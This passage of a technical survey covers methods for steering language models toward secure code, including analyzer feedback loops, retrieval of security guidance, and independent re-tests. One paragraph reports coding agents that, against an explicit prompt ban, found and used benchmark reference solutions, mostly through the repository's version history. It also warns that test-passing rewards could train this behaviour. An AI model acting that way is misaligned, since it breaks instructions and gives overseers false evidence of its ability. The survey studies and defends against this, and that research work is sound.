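Whether a check looks for suspicious code or for harm matters even more in training than in evaluation, because a model can learn to satisfy whatever produces its reward. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a reward that is withheld only if an attack on the program succeeds, so a false alarm from an analyzer doesn't reduce the model's reward. But the attacks are fixed before training, after another model has read the base model's solutions, so they target mistakes the base model already made and could miss new ones that appear during training. The method also keeps a separate reward for passing unit tests.

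Security tests can also reject secure code. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates tests that check the effect of an attack, regardless of how the program prevents it. For example, a page can block an unauthorized visitor with either an error or a redirect and still pass. A cross-site scripting test accepts any handling of the input that leaves no executable script in the page. AuraForge keeps a set of tests only if at least one of them fails on the known vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one. The generated tests wrongly rejected secure solutions 83% less often than tests written by people.

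AuraForge's tests also made better training rewards than human-written tests. Training Qwen3.5-4B with AuraForge's tests raised pass@1 by 19.7 points and the joint rate by 6.2, averaged over three languages. With human-written tests, the gains were 14.9 and 4.4 points. In both cases, the joint rate rose less than a third as much as pass@1, so most of the additional working solutions were vulnerable.

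Endor Labs' audit showed that passing the security tests does not prove that an agent devised the solution itself. Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined 5,174 SusVibes runs by 26 combinations of agent and model. The prompt forbade looking up the reference solution, but agents found and used it in 16% of the runs, mostly through the repository's version history. For one model, it was 40%. The SecureVibe team also noticed agents searching for the original fixes and prohibited it, but evidently a prohibition in the prompt does not stop every agent. AuraForge deletes the version history and installed copies of the solution, and blocks internet access while the agent works. Without such measures, a reward for passing security tests could train an agent to get better at finding the reference solution.

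## Static analyzers in the generation loop, tested against independent security checks

PurpCode used an analyzer's verdicts as a training reward. A developer can also give such verdicts to a trained model as it generates code, without further training or access to the model's internals. In the basic loop, the model writes a program, an analyzer scans it, and the model revises the program using the analyzer's report. This repeats until the analyzer reports no problems or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds.

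A loop that runs until Bandit reports no issues will score well on Bandit even if the programs are still vulnerable or no longer work, so such loops are easy to overrate.

### Two older loops

Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, introduced Feedback-Driven Security Patching (FDSP). One of their tasks is to count the rows in a database table whose name the caller supplies. GPT-4 pasted the name into the query, and Bandit reported a possible SQL injection. FDSP then works as follows:

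1. The model reads the program and the Bandit report and proposes several fixes. Here it suggested a query with placeholders, a list of approved table names, and a library that builds queries.
2. For each proposed fix, the model revises the program, several times if necessary.
3. The loop returns the first version in which Bandit finds nothing.

On 470 prompts taken from Stack Overflow, FDSP cut the share of GPT-4's programs that Bandit flagged from 40.2% to 7.4%. Giving GPT-4 only the Bandit report cut the share to 9.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on the proposed fixes. CodeQL, which did not guide the loop, flagged 17.9% of the programs before FDSP and 7.7% after it. Simply asking GPT-4 to check its code for security issues and fix any it found reduced the share flagged by CodeQL to 9.6%. On two smaller sets of prompts, this request led to slightly fewer CodeQL alerts than FDSP did.

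Alrashedy and colleagues ran no functional tests, and they acknowledge that the revisions could break programs. The row-counting task shows how. A placeholder in an SQL query can stand for a value but not for a table name, as GPT-4 itself noted in its list of fixes. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o used one for the table name anyway. Reduced to its core, the repair was:

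```python
cursor.execute(f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}")      # works, but Bandit flags it
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))   # no alert, but always fails
```

The paper counts the alert as resolved, although the database would reject the new query for every table.

Blyth and colleagues guard against such repairs by ranking any program that fails its unit tests below every program that passes. Their loop uses Bandit and the code-quality checker Pylint. Kadam's review calls this kind of acceptance check, separate from the tool that drives the loop, a gate. On the same 470 prompts, the share of GPT-4o's programs with Bandit alerts fell from over 40% to about 14%, and the share that passed their tests rose from about 37% to 47%. However, if the old and new versions both fail their tests, the loop keeps the one with less severe alerts. More than half of the final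 programs still failed, so for many of them, reducing alerts was enough for the loop to accept a new version.

Nazzal and Khreishah (2024), in *PromSec*, don't show the model the report at all. Their method repairs the code separately and then works backwards to a better prompt:

1. The model writes a program, and an analyzer (Bandit for Python) counts the weaknesses in it.
2. PromSec converts the program into a graph, usually one that shows the possible orders in which its parts can run.
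3. A trained neural network edits the graph to remove weaknesses while keeping it similar to the original.
4. PromSec turns the edited graph back into code, and the model writes a prompt that could have produced that code.
5. The model writes a new program from the new prompt, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

The aim is to find the prompt whose program c minimizes

α · k(c) + β · d(c, c₀)

where k(c) is the number of weaknesses and d(c, c₀) measures how far the program's function has moved from that of the original program c₀. The trial gave both terms equal weight.

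PromSec removed most of the weaknesses the analyzer counted in 100 test programs. But Nazzal and Khreishah judged function mainly by how similar the programs' graphs were, and two programs can have similar graphs and still return different results. They also ran 20 specially designed programs on random inputs, and all 20 behaved as before. Independent re-tests of PromSec found many more broken programs.

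### Alerts during generation

In FDSP and PromSec, the alert passes through several steps before it affects the code, so it is hard to tell how much the alert itself contributes. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested a more direct approach in November 2026. They call it "Steering", but a more specific name is rollback with the alert in the prompt:

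1. Semgrep scans the partial program after each line.
2. If Semgrep raises an alert, generation stops, and the software running the loop deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. The software adds the alert to the end of the user's message, with a recommended fix. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
4. The model continues from the remaining code. If the same alert returns, the model starts again from the first line, since an early decision such as importing a risky package may be the cause.

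The process allows at most five rollbacks per program. A second version inserts the alert into the code as a comment that begins "I will avoid this issue" and includes no recommended fix.

Lunghi and colleagues compared both versions with FDSP, PromSec and Self-Refine. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and revises its own program without an analyzer, so the results show how much revision alone can achieve.

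The study uses three Python benchmarks that differ in how well analyzer alerts match real vulnerabilities. RiskyPy should favor analyzers most, because it includes only tasks (73 in total) for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a test model's solution. On SecEvalPlus, analyzers rarely raise alerts. On the 84 BaxBench tasks in the study, the most common alert contradicts the task. None of the security oracles was an analyzer. On RiskyPy, GPT-5.1 judged both security and correctness.

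The RiskyPy scores are the least certain. Two experts labeled 50 of the programs as secure or insecure and agreed on only 33. The GPT-5.1 judge agreed with each expert on nearly three-quarters of the programs, and with their shared verdict on 85% of those 33. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one expert.

These are the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models. Token use counts the model's output relative to writing the program once.

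| Strategy | RiskyPy pass@1 | RiskyPy joint rate | RiskyPy token use | SecEvalPlus joint rate | BaxBench joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 52.5% | 1 | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 18.3 | 31.2% | 37.7% |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 9.8 | 31.2% | 2.4% |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 44.7% | 24.1 | 29.3% | 38.1% |
| Rollback, alert in a comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 1.9 | 34.3% | 38.9% |
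| Rollback, alert in the prompt | 82.2% | 64.4% | 1.7 | 34.8% | 28.6% |

On RiskyPy, rollback with the alert in the prompt raised the joint rate by almost 12 points, nearly as much as FDSP, which used more than five times as many tokens. Per 100 attempts, rollback cut the number of working but vulnerable programs from about 44 to 18 but raised the number of broken ones from 4 to 18.

Self-Refine gained 11 points without any analyzer, so an analyzer may not be necessary for most of this improvement. Rollback had the advantage of using fewer tokens, but it was slower than FDSP on RiskyPy, taking 9.6 times as long as the unguided model compared with 8.0, because it had to run Semgrep after every line and restart the request after every alert.

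The recommended fixes may also explain part of the gain. GPT-5.2 wrote them in advance for each Semgrep rule, so they contain knowledge that the alerts lack. When the rollback comment contained only the analyzer's message, DeepSeek's joint rate on RiskyPy fell to 45.7%, although the drop was not statistically significant. The study did not test whether a one-sentence security reminder in the prompt would have worked as well.

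No strategy significantly improved the other two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, on any benchmark. With the alert in the prompt, their joint rates on RiskyPy fell slightly, from 31.5% to 28.8% for the 14B model and from 34.7% to 30.6% for the 72B model.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

A loop can only fix flaws that its analyzer reports. On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the models' working programs failed a security test, but Bandit and Semgrep together flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs.

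On RiskyPy, the analyzers flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure working programs, but they also flagged most of the secure ones. The judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs secure. On BaxBench, alerts did not help identify which of DeepSeek's working applications were exploitable. Exploits succeeded against 38.6% of the flagged working applications and 41.0% of all working applications.

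Other studies have found similar error rates. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared analyzers with human-validated labels for 1,080 generated programs, 61% of which were secure. Semgrep classified nearly the same share as secure (60%), but only 65% of its reports on individual programs matched the labels, as did 61% of CodeQL's. In *SecureVibeBench* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, a manual review found that about half of the analyzers' alerts were false.

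### Alerts that contradict the task

Human programmers often ignore false alarms, which leaves working code alone, but the models in Lunghi and colleagues' trial usually changed their code in response. BaxBench requires each server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0 so that the tests can reach it from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule flags that address because it can expose a server to outsiders. In 83 cases, this alert interrupted a task for which the unguided model had written a working application. The models removed the required address in 79 of those cases, despite a prompt instruction to put the task first.

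A server without this setting typically accepts connections only from inside its own container, so it fails the functional tests and the exploits can't reach it. The share of DeepSeek's applications that an exploit broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, while the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%.

FDSP did even worse on BaxBench. It also changed the address, and only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications and none of the two Qwen models' applications still worked.

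The models did not change their code after every alert. Another Semgrep rule flags web requests to addresses received at runtime, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53% of these cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the task before the model reads them. They also suggest requiring the model either to fix each problem or to justify the flagged code from the specification, but they tested neither idea. Filtering would require a person or another model to identify the conflicting alerts.

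### Fixes that need restructuring

Some alerts have a simple fix. Python's standard XML parser is vulnerable to certain attacks, and a program can usually replace it with a hardened version that works the same way. Other fixes affect more of the program. A calculator that passes the user's text to `eval`, which runs it as Python code, needs a different way to compute the answer.

For each rule, the table below gives the percentage of cases where rollback turned a working but vulnerable program into a working and secure one, minus the percentage where it broke a program.

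| Flagged code | Usual fix | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard XML parser | swap the parser | −6 | +3 | +28 |
| `eval` | write a new evaluator | −32 | −33 | +64 |
| Loading pickled objects | change the storage format | −50 | −21 | +42 |
| Command passed to a shell | split it into separate arguments | −28 | −4 | −2 |

The Qwen models often removed the flagged code and then failed to build a working replacement. The larger model has five times as many parameters as the smaller one but did little better. DeepSeek could handle most of the fixes, but it is also newer and from a different developer, so the trial doesn't establish which difference mattered. Some figures also rest on few cases, with only six for the smaller Qwen model on pickled objects.

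The table probably makes rollback look better than it was. The paper labels a case "did nothing" if the alert remained or the original program was already secure, even if rollback then broke the program. Over three runs on BaxBench, DeepSeek wrote 166 working applications without guidance and about 121 with rollback, a loss of 45. Yet the paper counts only 32 broken cases for DeepSeek across all three benchmarks.

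### Fewer alerts without more security

Lunghi and colleagues also scored the RiskyPy programs as older studies had, by counting those that worked and raised no alerts. They compared four analyzer-guided strategies (the two rollback versions, FDSP with Bandit, and FDSP with Semgrep) on three models. By this measure, all 12 comparisons showed a significant gain, of 12 to 48 points. By the independent judge's assessment, only two showed a significant gain, FDSP with Bandit and rollback with the alert in the prompt, both on DeepSeek.

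False alarms explain much of the difference. The analyzers flagged 90% of DeepSeek's original RiskyPy programs, about half of which were secure. Rewriting a secure program until the alert disappears improves its analyzer score but not its security. In roughly one in ten of the RiskyPy cases where an alert had triggered a rollback, the alert disappeared and the program still worked, but it remained vulnerable.

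The drop in Bandit alerts in FDSP's original trial is therefore weak evidence of better security. Lunghi and colleagues' conclusions about FDSP and PromSec are also limited, because they had to adapt both methods. For example, they trained their own network for PromSec because its public release did not include the trained one.

### Loops with several tools

Additional tools can catch more kinds of error. *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback* (Sriram, Pandita et al., 2026) combines a compiler, CodeQL and KLEE, which explores a program's possible paths to find inputs that cause errors. The model has up to three attempts to write code that passes all three tools' checks. The loop stores successful repairs in a database and adds similar ones to later prompts.

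For CodeLlama-7B, the share of C and C++ programs with a critical CodeQL alert fell from 58.6% to 22.2%, and the share that failed to compile fell from 49.7% to 28.7%. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the share with CodeQL alerts fell from 36.4% to 1.5%, but a fifth of the programs still did not compile. Each score comes from a tool that also guided the repairs, so it has the same weakness as FDSP's Bandit score. The tasks also resembled programming contest problems, where security matters less than in a web application.

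*Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026) reports similar results for 5,000 C tasks, with security defects falling from 49% to 19% for CodeLlama-7B. It leaves to future work whether the tools or the retrieved repairs caused the reduction.

Shi and Zhang (2025), in *RESCUE*, measured the correctness of programs from two other tool-based loops. Codexity returns analyzer reports for up to three rounds, in this test from Semgrep. INDICT has model critics discuss the code's security and helpfulness with the aid of external tools. Shi and Zhang used the CodeGuard+ tasks and checked security with CodeQL. Averaged over six models, the changes in percentage points were:

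| Loop | Secure rate | pass@1 | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codexity | +6.1 | −7.4 | −1.7 |
| INDICT | +15.9 | −43.5 | −23.0 |

Both loops made the code look more secure and left developers with fewer programs that were secure and worked.

### Retrieving security guidance

An analyzer can flag problems only in existing code. Retrieval gives the model relevant security advice before it writes the final program, so it has no finished code to break when it applies the advice.

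RESCUE, Shi and Zhang's own method, draws on 704 vulnerabilities and their fixes from SafeCoder's training data. GPT-4o summarizes the examples for each CWE into guidelines for avoiding it. A separate program cuts each example from about 90 lines to 17 by removing code unrelated to the fix.

When a request arrives, the model writes a draft and describes what could make the task vulnerable. RESCUE compares this description and the library functions in the draft with its database, which gives two rankings of possible CWEs. It combines them with the score

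score(d) = Σᵢ Vᵢ(d) / (rᵢ(d) + 60)

where rᵢ(d) is the rank of CWE d in ranking i. Vᵢ(d) is 1 if d is among the top ten and similar enough to the request, and 0 otherwise. A CWE that ranks first by description and third by library functions scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. One that ranks first in one list and doesn't qualify in the other scores only 0.016. RESCUE then picks code examples from the best CWEs in a similar way, and adds them and the matching guidelines to the prompt.

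Shi and Zhang also tested three of the models on the Python, C and C++ tasks in CWEval, which doesn't rely on an analyzer:

| Model | CodeGuard+ pass@1 | CodeGuard+ joint rate | CWEval joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.3% → 86.2% | 51.2% → 64.8% | 36.8% → 43.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.7% → 77.3% | 58.2% → 63.0% | 51.5% → 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.4% → 83.5% | 64.6% → 69.7% | 52.8% → 65.4% |

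The joint rate rose on both benchmarks for all three models. Averaged over six models on CodeGuard+, the joint rate rose by 6.3 points, while pass@1 fell by 2.7 points. On general programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench scores rose by about a point on average, but GPT-4o-mini's score on BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve many library functions, fell from 54.6% to 45.2%.

How the examples were prepared mattered a great deal. Two of the three models tested had lower joint rates with the raw vulnerabilities and fixes in the prompt than with no help. Llama3.1-8B's joint rate was 53.7% with no help, 45.3% with the raw examples, and 56.2% with the full method. Shi and Zhang explain that unrelated code in the examples distracts the model and makes it harder to find the right example.

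*SEEK*, from October 2026, organizes its examples by the relationships between weaknesses. Its graph links 969 CWEs to one another and to 964 real vulnerabilities with their fixes. A planner model predicts which CWEs a request might lead to and sketches how the vulnerable code would look. SEEK then searches only the examples attached to each predicted CWE and its more specific subtypes, and ranks them by similarity to the planner's predictions. A second model call discards irrelevant examples and can rerun the planner once. If no relevant examples remain, the request goes to the code model unchanged.

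With Gemma 4 31B, SEEK raised the joint rate on CodeGuard+ from 64.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 from 93.6% to 89.6%. The number of working but vulnerable programs fell from about 29 to 12 per 100 attempts. The joint rate rose by 4.5 to 8.3 points for the other four models. The graph accounts for only part of the gain on Gemma, since searching all the examples without the graph gave a joint rate of 73.4%.

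SEEK's joint rate on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was 69.6%, compared with the 65.1% Shi and Zhang reported for RESCUE. But SEEK always used Gemma 4 31B to plan the search and select examples, while RESCUE used the code model to analyze the request, so some of SEEK's lead may come from using a newer model. The extra calls also take time. One representative task took about 32 seconds with Gemma 4, including 14 seconds to write the code.

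Both papers also tested vulnerability classes absent from their databases. Neither compared its method with a plain security reminder, and the retrieved advice may partly act as such a reminder.

The library of principles in *PRECEPT* brought no significant gain on SusVibes, but it helped agents avoid repeating known errors. After an agent had fixed a vulnerability, the same type reappeared in new sessions in 11.5% of cases with the library and 26.7% without it, while pass@1 held steady.

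## Independent re-tests of published methods

Researchers who design a steering method usually also choose the tasks, base models and security oracle used to test it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) re-tested four methods from other teams: SVEN's trained prefix, SafeCoder's fine-tuning, CodeGuard+'s constrained decoding and PromSec's analyzer-guided prompts. The study first appeared in March 2025 under a different title.

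### Both scores from the same programs

Dai and colleagues used 2,341 Python tasks. Of these, 1,140 came from BigCodeBench, with an average of 5.6 unit tests each. The other 1,201 came from SecCodePLT, a collection of security-related tasks that had no usable unit tests. To create tests, they had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B propose inputs and ran each task's reference solution on them to get the expected outputs. They call the extended collection SecCodePLT+.

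The researchers applied the methods to five open models with roughly 1 to 16 billion parameters, except that PromSec could not run on the smallest. Because PromSec needs only text access, they also tried it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, for a total of 21 combinations of method and model. They ran every program through the unit tests and three static analyzers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer), and counted it as secure only if no analyzer raised an alert.

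SecCodePLT+ was too hard to reveal much about steering, so the BigCodeBench results are more informative. GPT-4o solved 8.7% of SecCodePLT+ tasks, compared with 60.4% on BigCodeBench. Dai and colleagues attribute the low score to task difficulty, but the tests may also be stricter than the task descriptions, since a program fails if it handles an odd input differently from the reference solution. GPT-4o's joint rate was 4.0%, or about 48 programs. With so few successes, the joint rate changed significantly in only two of the 21 combinations.

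### Three analyzers, three answers

The analyzers gave very different verdicts on the same code. These are their results for the 1,140 BigCodeBench programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote after SafeCoder training:

| Analyzer | Programs flagged | Secure rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 14 | 98.8% |
| Bandit | 287 | 74.8% |
| Bearer | 395 | 65.4% |

CodeQL rated almost every program secure for all the models, including the unsteered ones, so steering could barely improve the CodeQL scores. Dai and colleagues had reproduced the original papers' CodeQL scores on those papers' own tasks, so their CodeQL installation was not at fault.

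Bearer's most common alert was for broken or risky cryptography (CWE-327), which it reported 200 times. Some of these alerts may be harmless, for instance if a program uses an outdated hash function only to spot duplicate files. Bandit reported slightly more vulnerabilities overall than Bearer, but it missed weak hashes (CWE-328) and password hashes that are too quick to compute (CWE-916).

Whether a method appeared to improve security could depend on the analyzer. On SecCodePLT+, PromSec made the code of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Mistral-7B less secure when measured with Bearer but more secure when measured with Bandit.

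The manual review by Dai and colleagues shows how often each analyzer was wrong. It covered SecCodePLT+ programs that Mistral wrote with SVEN. The paper gives the sample size as 44, but every row of its results table adds up to 42 programs, 21 of them vulnerable.

| Analyzer | Vulnerable programs missed, of 21 | Secure programs flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 19 | 0 |
| Bandit | 18 | 2 |
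| Bearer | 12 | 6 |

Even combined, the three analyzers missed at least seven of the 21 vulnerable programs. Individually they caught two, three and nine, so together they caught at most 14. Between a third and a half of the programs that all three passed were vulnerable. The sample is small and covers one method on one model, but it suggests that even the study's stricter definition of "secure" is too lenient.

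Such misses are common outside this study too. Kadam cites one test in which CodeQL found 27 of 120 manually confirmed vulnerabilities in Java, and another in which a C/C++ analyzer warned about 52% of the commits that introduced real vulnerabilities. At least 76% of that analyzer's warnings were irrelevant.

### The joint results

On BigCodeBench, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec mostly lowered the joint rate. PromSec lowered it the most, by more than half on Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. In a few cases, such as SafeCoder on Qwen2.5-Coder, the change was too small to be significant. The abstract's claim that "many techniques" degrade the base model by more than 50% is stronger than the cases described in the text support. Those cases are the two for PromSec, plus SVEN and SafeCoder on CodeLlama, where correctness on SecCodePLT+ fell by more than 50%.

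The paper gives exact figures for PromSec on the two commercial models:

| BigCodeBench | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with PromSec | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure rate, Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| Secure rate, Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| pass@1 | 50.8% | 31.7% | 60.4% | 46.2% |
| Joint rate | 32.2% | 24.5% | 37.7% | 35.6% |
| Working but vulnerable | 18.6% | 7.2% | 22.7% | 10.6% |
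| SAFE@1 | 0.4445 | 0.3810 | 0.4794 | 0.4765 |

The paper reports that GPT-3.5's score on SAFE, the measure that gives partial credit, fell by 28%, but the fall calculated from the printed values is 14%. The error remains in the 2026 version. The joint rate fell by 24% in relative terms, close to the 23% stated in the text.

PromSec looks better in the row for working but vulnerable programs, calculated here from pass@1 and the joint rate, than in the paper's summary. On GPT-4o, it reduced the number of these programs by about 12 per 100 attempts. Secure, working programs fell by only two per 100, which was not statistically significant, and broken programs rose by 14. A developer who worries most about adopting vulnerable code might accept that trade-off. On GPT-3.5, secure, working programs fell by almost eight per 100, which is much harder to justify.

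PromSec uses Bandit to guide its revisions, yet Bandit flagged about a quarter of GPT-4o's programs with or without PromSec. The re-test may therefore not have reproduced PromSec's best performance on this model.

CodeGuard+ was a partial exception, significantly raising the joint rate on CodeLlama and Mistral but making no significant difference on the other three models. However, Dai and colleagues chose its required and forbidden phrases based on weaknesses that the scanners had reported in the base model's code. The same scanners then evaluated its output, giving CodeGuard+ an advantage over SVEN and SafeCoder, which did not use this information.

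Another reason to doubt the gains on CodeLlama and Mistral is that most CodeGuard+ programs from these models were indented with three spaces instead of four, and the researchers corrected this with a script before running the unit tests. Many programs might have failed without that repair. On Mistral, Bearer and Bandit both rated the CodeGuard+ programs less secure than the base model's, so the joint rate probably rose because more programs worked.

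### Programs that lost their risky code

Dai and colleagues also took the BigCodeBench tasks for which the base model had written a secure, working program and counted how often the steered model's program was still secure but no longer worked. The first column below is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Secure, working programs before steering | Broken with SVEN | Broken with SafeCoder | Broken with CodeGuard+ | Broken with PromSec |
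|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | about 149 | 69% | 73% | 34% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 310 | 34% | 21% | 17% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 222 | 59% | 28% | 40% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 69 | 72% | 84% | 9% | 62% |
| StarCoder-1B | 19 | 68% | 53% | 58% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 367 | – | – | – | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 430 | – | – | – | 17% |

The 21 percentages average 49%, although the paper prints an average of 42%. Both figures overstate the net loss because they cover only tasks that the base model had solved, leaving out those that only the steered model solved. CodeGuard+ broke a third of CodeLlama's secure, working programs but still raised the joint rate, so it must have gained more such programs on other tasks than it lost. If the models sampled their output at random, a second run of the base model would also have failed some of the tasks it had solved before.

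The paper's most dramatic percentage is based on very few programs. CodeGuard+ made 80% of StarCoder's working but vulnerable programs secure, but those programs no longer worked. StarCoder's percentages are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that the 80% represents four programs out of five.

To learn why programs had stopped working, the researchers read all the cases in which DeepSeek-Coder's working but vulnerable program had become "secure" and broken. There were 183, converted here from percentages to counts:

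| What had happened | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky code removed | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| Nonsense, such as one word repeated | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Code for a different task | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Still vulnerable, but the analyzers missed it | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other, such as a missing import | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 |

The model left out the risky code in 60% to 92% of the cases, depending on the method, which raises the secure rate without repairing anything.

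These percentages describe only the broken programs. DeepSeek-Coder had written 146 working but vulnerable programs before steering, and SVEN turned 69 of them into secure but broken ones. Any programs that SVEN made secure without breaking are among the remaining 77, so the table can't show how often steering succeeded.

Steering sometimes added vulnerabilities too. One task was to copy a spreadsheet to a new file and return its contents. The crucial line changed as follows:

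```python
new_df.to_excel(new_path)               # base model
os.system(f'cp {old_path} {new_path}')  # with CodeGuard+
```

The base model's program wrote the new file with a spreadsheet library. With CodeGuard+, the program passed the file names to the operating system's command line, where an attacker can run a command by putting it in a file name. Dai and colleagues found new alerts in an average of 4.1% of the previously secure BigCodeBench programs and 6.9% of those from SecCodePLT+.

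### Old models and imperfect judges

Dai and colleagues chose small, older models to match the original trials. This is a fair way to check the original claims, but it shows less about how the methods would affect a current model. The researchers argue that their general findings will still hold because the problems come from the design of the methods. They did not test this, and their own results suggest that the model matters, since PromSec did far less harm to GPT-4o than to Qwen2.5-Coder.

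PromSec also lowered the joint rate on all three benchmarks in a later trial by Lunghi and colleagues, which used the much newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

The evidence on SafeCoder conflicts. In the SecVecCoder trial, SafeCoder raised the joint rate of six slightly newer models by 3 to 15 points. The difference in tasks probably explains the conflict better than the difference in models. All 17 tasks in that trial concerned weaknesses covered in SafeCoder's training, whereas BigCodeBench consists of ordinary programming tasks, and the analyzers report any weakness they recognize. SafeCoder may well fix the flaws it was trained to fix and still do more harm than good across everyday requests.

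Unit tests measured the loss of correctness, so that result doesn't depend on the analyzers, but the study's joint rates do. If the analyzers missed flaws equally often before and after steering, all the joint rates would be too high but the comparisons would still be roughly right. However, SafeCoder's five overlooked vulnerabilities in the table above show that misses can also favor a steered model. In a separate re-test, Tessa and colleagues also measured joint rates far below the secure rates that CodeQL reported.

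Each result comes from a single run, except those for Qwen2.5-Coder, which the researchers repeated three times with consistent results. They explain that one full run took 430 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

Kadam's October 2026 review tested current models. It covers 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, 182 of which target security. In 76% of the results it collected, the technique improved the quality it targeted, but 28% did not report the effect on correctness.

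Kadam then ran ten techniques on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and compared them with best-of-n, a simple alternative that used the same number of model calls. The model writes n programs for the same request. Best-of-n discards those that fail the examples in the prompt, then picks the remaining program with the least serious analyzer findings. It uses the analyzer only to choose among finished programs, so it can't break one by trying to repair it.

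These are some of the results with four model calls per task. The flagged share covers the 470 Stack Overflow prompts from FDSP's trial.

| Technique | Opus 5.5, CWEval joint rate | Opus 5.5, BaxBench joint rate | Opus 5.5, flagged | Gemma 4 31B, CWEval joint rate | Gemma 4 31B, BaxBench joint rate | Gemma 4 31B, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 74.9% | 58.5% | 42.7% | 49.5% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
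| Self-Refine | 71.7% | 59.5% | 38.1% | 48.0% | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| Analyzer loop | 79.9% | 61.5% | 13.8% | 56.3% | 38.4% | 15.4% |
| Best of four | 78.2% | 60.5% | 31.2% | 55.4% | 40.1% | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, then best of four | – | – | – | 56.2% | 38.2% | 27.7% |

The analyzer loop cut the share of flagged programs by about two-thirds on both models, but its share of programs that were both secure and correct was within two points of best-of-four, well inside the margin of error. Reinforcement learning that rewarded passing tests and clean analyzer reports also reduced alerts on Gemma, with no clear gain in programs that were both secure and correct.

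A written instruction naming the desired quality had inconsistent effects. With one call per task, it lowered the CWEval joint rate by 1 to 9 points on three of the four models and raised it by 11 points on the fourth, Gemma 4 31B.

Kadam's larger comparison tested 66 techniques on Gemma 4 31B, 29 of which aim at security. Kadam retrained SafeCoder, PurpCode and SecCoderX for this model, which partly answers the objection that re-tests use outdated models. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 produced fewer alerts from CyberSecEval's detector than best-of-n did, but only six had a higher joint rate on CWEval, and none of those six improvements was statistically clear. Only CodeChain, which targets readability, clearly beat best-of-n, and chance alone would produce about two such wins among 66 techniques.

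By point estimates, 51 of the 66 techniques still improved on one ordinary attempt, including seven of the ten that involve training. A trained model usually needs one call per task, while best-of-n needed about four in the main comparison, so a company that serves millions of requests may prefer to pay for training once. When Kadam gave best-of-n only two calls, three of the ten training methods beat it on every measure they targeted.

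The experiments also cast doubt on HumanEval as a measure of lost correctness. Three kinds of training lowered Gemma 4 31B's score on HumanEval+ by 8 to 11 points, from 96.1%. On programming contests held after July 1, 2026, which the model can't have seen in training, all three versions scored within half a point of the original. Gemma may have memorized HumanEval solutions that further training disturbed, or its score may have been so close to the maximum that it was more likely to fall than rise. Kadam could not distinguish between these explanations. The contest scores also have a margin of error of about six points, so a smaller real loss could have gone unnoticed. The older models in the SVEN and SafeCoder trials scored far below the maximum, so a near-maximum starting score can't explain their losses.

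Kadam reimplemented or adapted all 66 techniques. Of the 52 with a published result to check against, 48 came within 5% of it. The main weakness for security is that the large comparison used one mid-sized model and mostly short tasks.

The choice of model mattered more than any technique. With one ordinary attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 had a CWEval joint rate 25 points above Gemma 4 31B's, while the best technique with four calls added 9 points to Gemma's. Even so, on the repository tasks in SusVibes, every frontier model Kadam tested had a functional pass rate 38 to 44 points higher than its security pass rate.

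## Tests on vulnerability classes absent from training

No training set covers every way a program can be vulnerable. *SEEK*'s graph of weaknesses contains 969 CWEs, while SafeCoder's training data covers 25. A steering method is much more useful if it also helps with classes it was not trained on. To test this, researchers hold some classes out of the training data, then compare the steered model with the base model on tasks that target those classes. If the gain is close to the gain on trained classes, the benefit has carried over.

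### Familiar mistakes under new numbers

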